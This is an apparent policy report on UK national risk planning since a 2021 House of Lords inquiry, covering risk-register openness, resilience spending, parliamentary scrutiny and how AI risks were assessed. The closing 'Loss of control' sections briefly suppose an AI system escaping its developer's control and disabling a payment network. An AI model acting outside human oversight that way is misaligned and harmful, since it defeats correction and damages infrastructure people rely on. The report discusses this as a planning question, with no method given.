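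In late 2026, the UK has neither the independent office nor a Chief Risk Officer of the kind the committee described. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee has taken up the question of leadership again, but its main proposals would strengthen the centre of government without adding anyone outside government to judge its work. It wants a Cabinet minister whose only job is resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer of the highest civil service rank. The minister could argue for resilience when ministers divide up money, although Sir Oliver Letwin told the 2021 inquiry that such a minister would lack the rank to win those arguments.

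### How much to publish

Ministers have moved further on publication. The 2023 register plotted most risks individually, whereas the 2020 edition had combined them into 38 groups. In its June 2026 reply to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, the government said that it was now "transparent by default" and that it declassified and shared NSRA information except in a small number of highly sensitive areas. This is very close to the presumption of publication the committee had asked for. The 2026 register has 223 pages, compared with about 140 in 2020, and comes with a 25-page guide for new readers.

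The strongest reason for keeping some things secret is that a list of weaknesses is useful to an enemy. The government made this argument in the same reply when it refused to publish a list of the technologies Britain most needs to control for itself, saying that doing so might reveal "specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". The argument is strongest for details such as which substation has no backup, and much weaker for the likelihood of a heatwave or the number of deaths officials expect from a pandemic.

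Supporters of openness can point to the years before Covid-19. Brinton listed seven exercises and reports on disease outbreaks between 2015 and 2018, including Exercise Alice, the MERS rehearsal. An NHS doctor, Moosa Qureshi, had to bring a series of legal challenges before he could see and publish them. Had these been public, outside experts might have asked why the government had not acted on the lessons. But the officials who ran the exercises knew the results and the government still failed to use them, so secrecy was only part of the problem.

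In its response, the government claimed that officials already shared information with Local Resilience Forums by default. Ten months later Baroness Twycross, who chaired London's forum, told the Lords that departments often asked forums to plan for a risk without giving them the government's planning assumptions. When forums did receive the assumptions, she said, they could not see what they were based on. She wanted the law to require departments to share what they knew.

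The registers since 2023 suggest that the government can publish much more than it did in 2020 without unacceptable harm. It has published three editions on the more open model, and probably would not have continued if the first had seriously damaged security. There is also little sign so far that publicity has made officials avoid awkward subjects, as David Blagden feared. The 2026 edition, for example, added interference in the democratic process, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026).

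Critics now complain more about how ministers communicate with the public than about the register. The Joint Committee wanted the government to avoid being "unduly opaque", and objected especially to how little the government had published of its review of relations with China. The National Resilience Committee also found that the government had not communicated risks openly or consistently enough (UK Parliament, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026). The Cabinet Office writes the register for professionals and directs households to a separate website, so even a very frank edition may not reach most people.

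### Money and Parliament

Britain has since adopted a spending target with a different purpose from the committee's. NATO members have agreed to spend 1.5% of GDP on security and resilience, and Britain has committed to doing so by 2035. That is about £45 billion a year, based on a GDP of roughly £3 trillion. The definition covers protecting infrastructure and networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry. The government expects to reach the target in 2027, eight years early, which suggests that much existing spending counts towards it. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy warned that this would be "a limited achievement" if it led to no spending beyond what the 2025 Spending Review had already allocated.

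The Lords committee had wanted to identify the gaps in preparedness first and then work out the sum needed to fill them. Setting spending at a fixed share of GDP does not determine whether to buy flood defences or protective clothing. The government also lacked good figures to start from. In December 2023 the National Audit Office found that the government did not know how much it was spending on managing extreme weather risks.

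In 2022 ministers promised England's 38 Local Resilience Forums £7.5 million a year for three years. Shared equally, that is about £200,000 a year each, enough for a few members of staff. The committee had proposed a register of ageing infrastructure to show where repairs were most urgent. In the debate, Neville-Rolfe told Mair that she did not think the government could commit to one but would keep the idea under review.

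Ministers accepted a yearly debate on the NSRA in 2022, but Parliament has received an annual statement on resilience instead. A minister made a statement on 14 July 2026, the day the latest register came out, and the government has said that the annual statements will continue. Members can question a minister after a statement, but a debate gives them more time to discuss the details. In 2023 Lord Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, an independent group that promotes resilience, warned that the statement could become formulaic. He asked for both Houses to debate it every year. The National Resilience Committee now wants the Prime Minister to deliver the statement.

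Parliament has not set up the joint committee on resilience that the Lords proposed, although ministers said they would welcome one. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy does part of the work proposed for the new committee, with mixed success. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology declined to send a minister to give evidence to the committee's latest inquiry. The committee then asked the government to publish the name of the minister responsible for each commitment in the government's security strategy. The government replied that it had assigned a lead department to each objective internally, but it did not agree to publish a list.

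Ministers have also moved slightly towards one of the proposals they refused. The committee wanted energy companies to tell regulators about near misses. A cyber security bill that was before Parliament in June 2026 would make operators of essential services, including energy, transport, health and water, report more of the harmful cyber incidents they suffer. They would have to notify the national cyber security agency within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. The bill does not cover failures with other causes, such as storms or worn-out parts. In November the National Resilience Committee asked for a legal duty on companies and public bodies to test regularly how they would cope with an emergency.

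## Artificial intelligence in the evidence, the report and later risk assessments

The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records the committee's main evidence on artificial intelligence (AI), which four witnesses gave on 13 January 2021. Dr Stephen Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Dr Simon Beard was a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also in Cambridge. Caroline Gorski ran R2 Data Labs at Rolls-Royce, and John Thornhill was innovation editor of the *Financial Times*.

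Witnesses mostly described AI as something that would make existing dangers worse. None explained how an advanced system might escape human control. Thornhill came closest when he said that experts disagreed widely about existential risk from AI, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell at one end and Rodney Brooks at the other.

### What the four witnesses wanted

Cave objected to treating AI as a single risk. He said a parliamentary committee studying the steam engine 200 years ago might have worried about exploding engines and missed the industrialisation of war and the rapid growth of cities. He thought the national assessment was making a similar mistake by picking out cyberattacks and disinformation because they were fairly distinct. Speaking a week after the storming of the US Capitol, he asked the Lords committee to imagine the same political anger after driverless lorries had put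 a few million truck drivers out of work. He also warned that automating hospitals and the energy grid could make them more complex and harder to oversee.

The existing list mixed causes with outcomes, so a cyberattack appeared beside a flood. He proposed starting instead from a few outcomes the country wants to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Every department would then work out how technology, unemployment and other causes might contribute to each one.

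Beard was the most direct about timing. He said technological risks needed action now but would not reach their full extent "for years to come", while the NSRA covered only the immediate future. His centre had found that the Ministry of Defence assessed the risks of new technologies when it bought them, but only under current conditions, without considering how they would interact with whatever else existed in 10, 20 or 30 years. The AI danger he described in most detail was already present. Attackers were using AI to deceive people, who are often the weakest point in cybersecurity. He wanted the government to open its assessments to outside review, and he wanted engineers to regard safety as part of the job, as bridge builders like his father did.

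Thornhill had been experimenting with GPT-3, a text generator made by OpenAI, and expected such systems to multiply disinformation. He also imagined swarms of drones with facial recognition attacking a city. He recommended national resilience exercises like Sweden's, extended to include teachers, farmers and other ordinary citizens.

Gorski distinguished between fair, trustworthy and safe AI, which people tend to confuse. An AI system is fair if it does not reinforce existing prejudice. It is trustworthy, in her sense, if its developers can give assurance that it will behave as they expect throughout its life. They have to keep checking this because a system that continues to learn can drift. It is safe if its results do not harm people physically, psychologically, economically or politically. A system could therefore be trustworthy and still "reliably nefarious". She thought public discussion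 was not yet mature enough for proper questions about safety and needed to mature quickly. Rolls-Royce had just published its own method for checking industrial AI, which it first developed for robots that inspect engine parts. Gorski asked the government to bring more voices into the debate, especially from industries where a fault can kill people.

None of the four gave a date by which AI might cause a disaster, and only part of what they wanted could have gone into a risk register.

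### Irreversible harm and the velocity of a risk

CSER's written evidence focused more on the worst cases. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues distinguished global catastrophes, which kill more than ten million people by the lower thresholds in use, from existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Existential risks allow no meaningful recovery, so any response has to come before the damage is irreversible.

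They proposed that Britain take an early lead in seeking international bans and arms control agreements on military AI, particularly where it could affect nuclear forces. They also wanted the government to pay for regulation, auditing and academic research that would hold developers to account, and to assess a technology's risks at the earliest stages of development, before anyone buys or deploys it.

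A programme at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed assessing the "velocity of a risk", meaning how fast its likelihood or impact is changing. Suppose two disasters each have a 0.1% chance of happening this year, but the chance of the second doubles every year. Over two years their chances are about 0.2% and 0.3%, close enough to share a column on the matrix. Over five years they are about 0.5% and 3.1%. Officials would see this difference from the start if they recorded the rate of change alongside the score.

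The committee discussed velocity in its chapter on risk assessment, and its call for more frequent reviews of fast-changing risks partly met the proposal. CLTR made a related request after the 2023 register came out, asking officials to assess the country's vulnerability to both sudden and slow risks and to include each risk's source and velocity.

Biotechnology raised many of the same problems. Dr Cassidy Nelson told the committee that the technologies needed to engineer a biological weapon were "rapidly progressing". Dr Piers Millett's warning about neglecting rare but very damaging events applies equally to an engineered pandemic and an AI catastrophe.

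### What reached the report

In its report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning named AI as one of the case studies on which it had taken evidence, and mentioned it again in a passage on international efforts. None of the report's first 39 numbered conclusions and recommendations mentions AI. The summary does not mention it either, but refers more generally to the malicious use of "technologies which could be used for good or ill".

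The report gives a box each to the case studies of biological security, severe space weather, the Icelandic eruption of 2010 and the damaged dam at Toddbrook Reservoir, but none to AI. Nelson's warning appears on the first page of the introduction.

The committee took up more of the advice about method than the advice about AI. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, it cited Beard's view that work on possible futures should be transparent, open to challenge and involve a diverse group of people. The committee's proposals for longer assessments, less secrecy and planning around shared consequences match much of what Beard and Cave had asked for, although other witnesses wanted these too.

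The committee did notice one gap that mattered for AI. In June 2021 the Prime Minister announced an Office for Science and Technology Strategy to give the government information on emerging technologies. Sir Patrick Vallance, who also reviewed the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), was to lead it. He told the committee that there were no plans for the office's insights to inform the NSRA. The committee reported this in its description of recent policy, without comment.

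### Could general reforms have covered AI?

Cave's evidence can be used to defend the committee's silence. If AI is a general technology that contributes to many disasters, a separate entry for it would miss most of its effects, and better planning for those disasters would help whatever their cause. The committee made a similar argument about risk in general, writing that "generalised resilience" was the right response to increasingly unpredictable dangers. Professor Tim Watson, a cyber security specialist at Warwick, told the committee that listing specific dangers is useful but preparing too closely for them often damages resilience to everything else.

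This works well for some of the harms the witnesses described. A hospital that loses power needs the same generators and fuel whether the cause is a storm or an attacker using AI. Clear channels for communicating with the public in an emergency would help against disinformation, whether people or machines produce it.

Planning around shared consequences works badly for the harms that concerned Avin and colleagues. Fuel stocks and regular exercises help a country recover, but an existential disaster would leave it without the means to do so. They recommended making the power and food systems more resilient, but also wanted policies aimed at particular technologies. The committee also called for more spending on prevention. But the useful preventive measures for AI, such as testing a system before release or placing legal duties on its developer, have little in common with flood defences or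 stocks of protective clothing, and a planner who starts from shared consequences has no particular reason to think of them.

There is also an administrative problem, because Lead Government Departments are responsible for listed risks. If AI appears only as a possible cause of other entries, the health department may plan for an engineered pandemic and the energy department for a blackout, while no department is responsible for the AI systems that made both more likely. Cave recognised part of this problem. He called clear departmental responsibility crucial, though it also encouraged departments to work in isolation, and he wanted departments with digital expertise to advise all the others. That would have been a good arrangement, but it would have required someone to name AI explicitly.

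### What each window would have covered

A two-year assessment made when the committee reported, in December 2021, would have run until December 2023, and a five-year one until December 2026.

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to the GPT-3 system that Thornhill had tried. Within a year the British government had held an international AI Safety Summit. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, was answering MPs' questions on AI governance by 8 November 2023, according to the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2023). All of this falls inside the two-year window, so if officials failed to foresee how quickly text generators would spread, the length of the window was not the reason.

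The longer window would have made more difference to the assessment of cyberattacks. In January 2021, Lord Rees had asked whether widespread expertise in AI would make them worse. In July 2026, Defence Online (2026) reported, alongside the government's new risk register, that AI was making such attacks more sophisticated and more common. That date is well outside a two-year assessment made in 2021 but inside a five-year one.

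In early 2024 another Lords committee, the Communications and Digital Committee, gave existential risks from AI a "non-zero likelihood" but did not expect them within three years. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* records that Lord Strasburger quoted this in the debate on the committee's report and said it was not very reassuring for anyone hoping to live longer than that. An official who accepted the committee's judgement could leave the risk out of a two-year assessment, but a five-year assessment would extend two years beyond the period the judgement covered.

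But a longer window would not have made the forecasts any better. Beard told the 2021 inquiry that some trained forecasters can make very good predictions about 12 months ahead, but that there is no real evidence that anyone has a special ability to predict further ahead. AI also changes a great deal within the period a single assessment covers. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* says that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold to 256-fold in two years and more than 32,000-fold in five. Such fast growth would be hard to sustain, but even at half the speed, a single score would have to cover very different systems. Frequent reassessment is therefore probably more useful for AI than a long window.

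### How ministers came to call AI a chronic risk

In the January 2023 debate, Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that he had joined the committee hoping it would grapple with existential risks, particularly from technologies such as AI. He said planning was inadequate for both climate change and artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Lord Rees warned about engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks and wanted the government to plan perhaps 20 years ahead, but he did not mention AI in his speech.

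Baroness Neville-Rolfe, replying for the government, classed AI and climate change as chronic risks. She said these posed continuous challenges and required a different type of response from acute risks such as flooding or terrorism.

The register published that August followed the same division. In the foreword, the minister named AI as a source of both opportunities and risks. But the Cabinet Office reserved the register's scored entries for acute risks, which it defined as discrete events requiring an emergency response. It said that chronic risks needed a separate process and that leaving them out made the register more usable for emergency planners. The register instead covered them in a short passage after the matrix (UK Government, 2023).

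The separate process produced the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (July 2025), which covers 26 risks under seven themes. One of the risks is "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". The entry focuses on the most capable AI models. It describes biased decisions, fraud, child abuse images, disinformation, job losses, a possible arms race between states, and the risk that safety measures may fail to keep up with the technology. It contains no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system.

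The analysis gives no likelihood or impact score to AI or any of the other 25 risks. The UK Government explained that the usual probability-based assessments are less effective for chronic risks because these are systemic and long-lasting. Officials instead reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The resulting diagram links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including organised crime and disinformation. The two acute risks are cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to one label, advanced AI may be used to design bioweapons.

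This is close to what Cave had proposed, since it treats AI as contributing to many risks, though it includes no estimate of how much AI adds to each one. The diagram shows planners that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but not whether that should move such an attack to another column of the matrix.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot easily stop it. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have identified theoretical ways this could happen, but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain.

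In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next National Risk Register would include such scenarios. In his written answer for the Cabinet Office, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dan Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including them. He said that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the government kept its scenarios under review to ensure they were the most appropriate for emergency preparedness. Loss-of-control scenarios were instead in the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

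The new edition came out in July. Its additions include cyberattacks on water infrastructure, digital infrastructure and police systems, and a mass failure of IT systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. AI could contribute to any of these attacks, but the scenarios are not about AI itself. None of the six "spotlight risks" in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) concerns AI either. In a progress report published the same day, the UK government listed AI among longer-term challenges, citing its effects on jobs and the spread of realistic fake videos.

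When asked in November 2025 whether the government had assessed the national security risks of superintelligent AI, the minister Baroness Lloyd (2025) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about it but that its development "must be taken seriously". She referred to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and is gathering evidence on the risks. She gave much the same answer in December.

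The 2019 assessment included a new infectious disease despite low confidence, so uncertainty is a weak reason for having no public scenario. It is a good reason, though, not to publish a precise figure, as the estimate of 100 deaths from that disease showed. The committee's proposed impact-vulnerability matrix would have suited loss of control over AI well, because it needs no agreed probability.

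The division between chronic and acute risks is harder to defend for AI. Climate change is a chronic risk, yet the government scores the floods and heatwaves that it makes worse. AI capabilities also grow over years, but a system that escaped its developer's control and disabled a payment network could cause the damage in a day. That would meet the government's definition of an acute risk, a discrete event requiring an emergency response. The government also recognises that AI could develop quickly. In March 2026, Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote for DSIT in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress with transformative impacts" on society and national security.

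The better argument for DSIT's separate register is that emergency planners could do little with a loss-of-control scenario, whereas a specialist department can work on prevention. Roger Hargreaves gave a similar reason for leaving out a large meteor strike. But local responders would still have to deal with the consequences of a loss of control, and they plan from the NSRA. In his answer, Jarvis did not say whether DSIT estimates how likely its loss-of-control scenarios are, or whether responders can see the scenarios.
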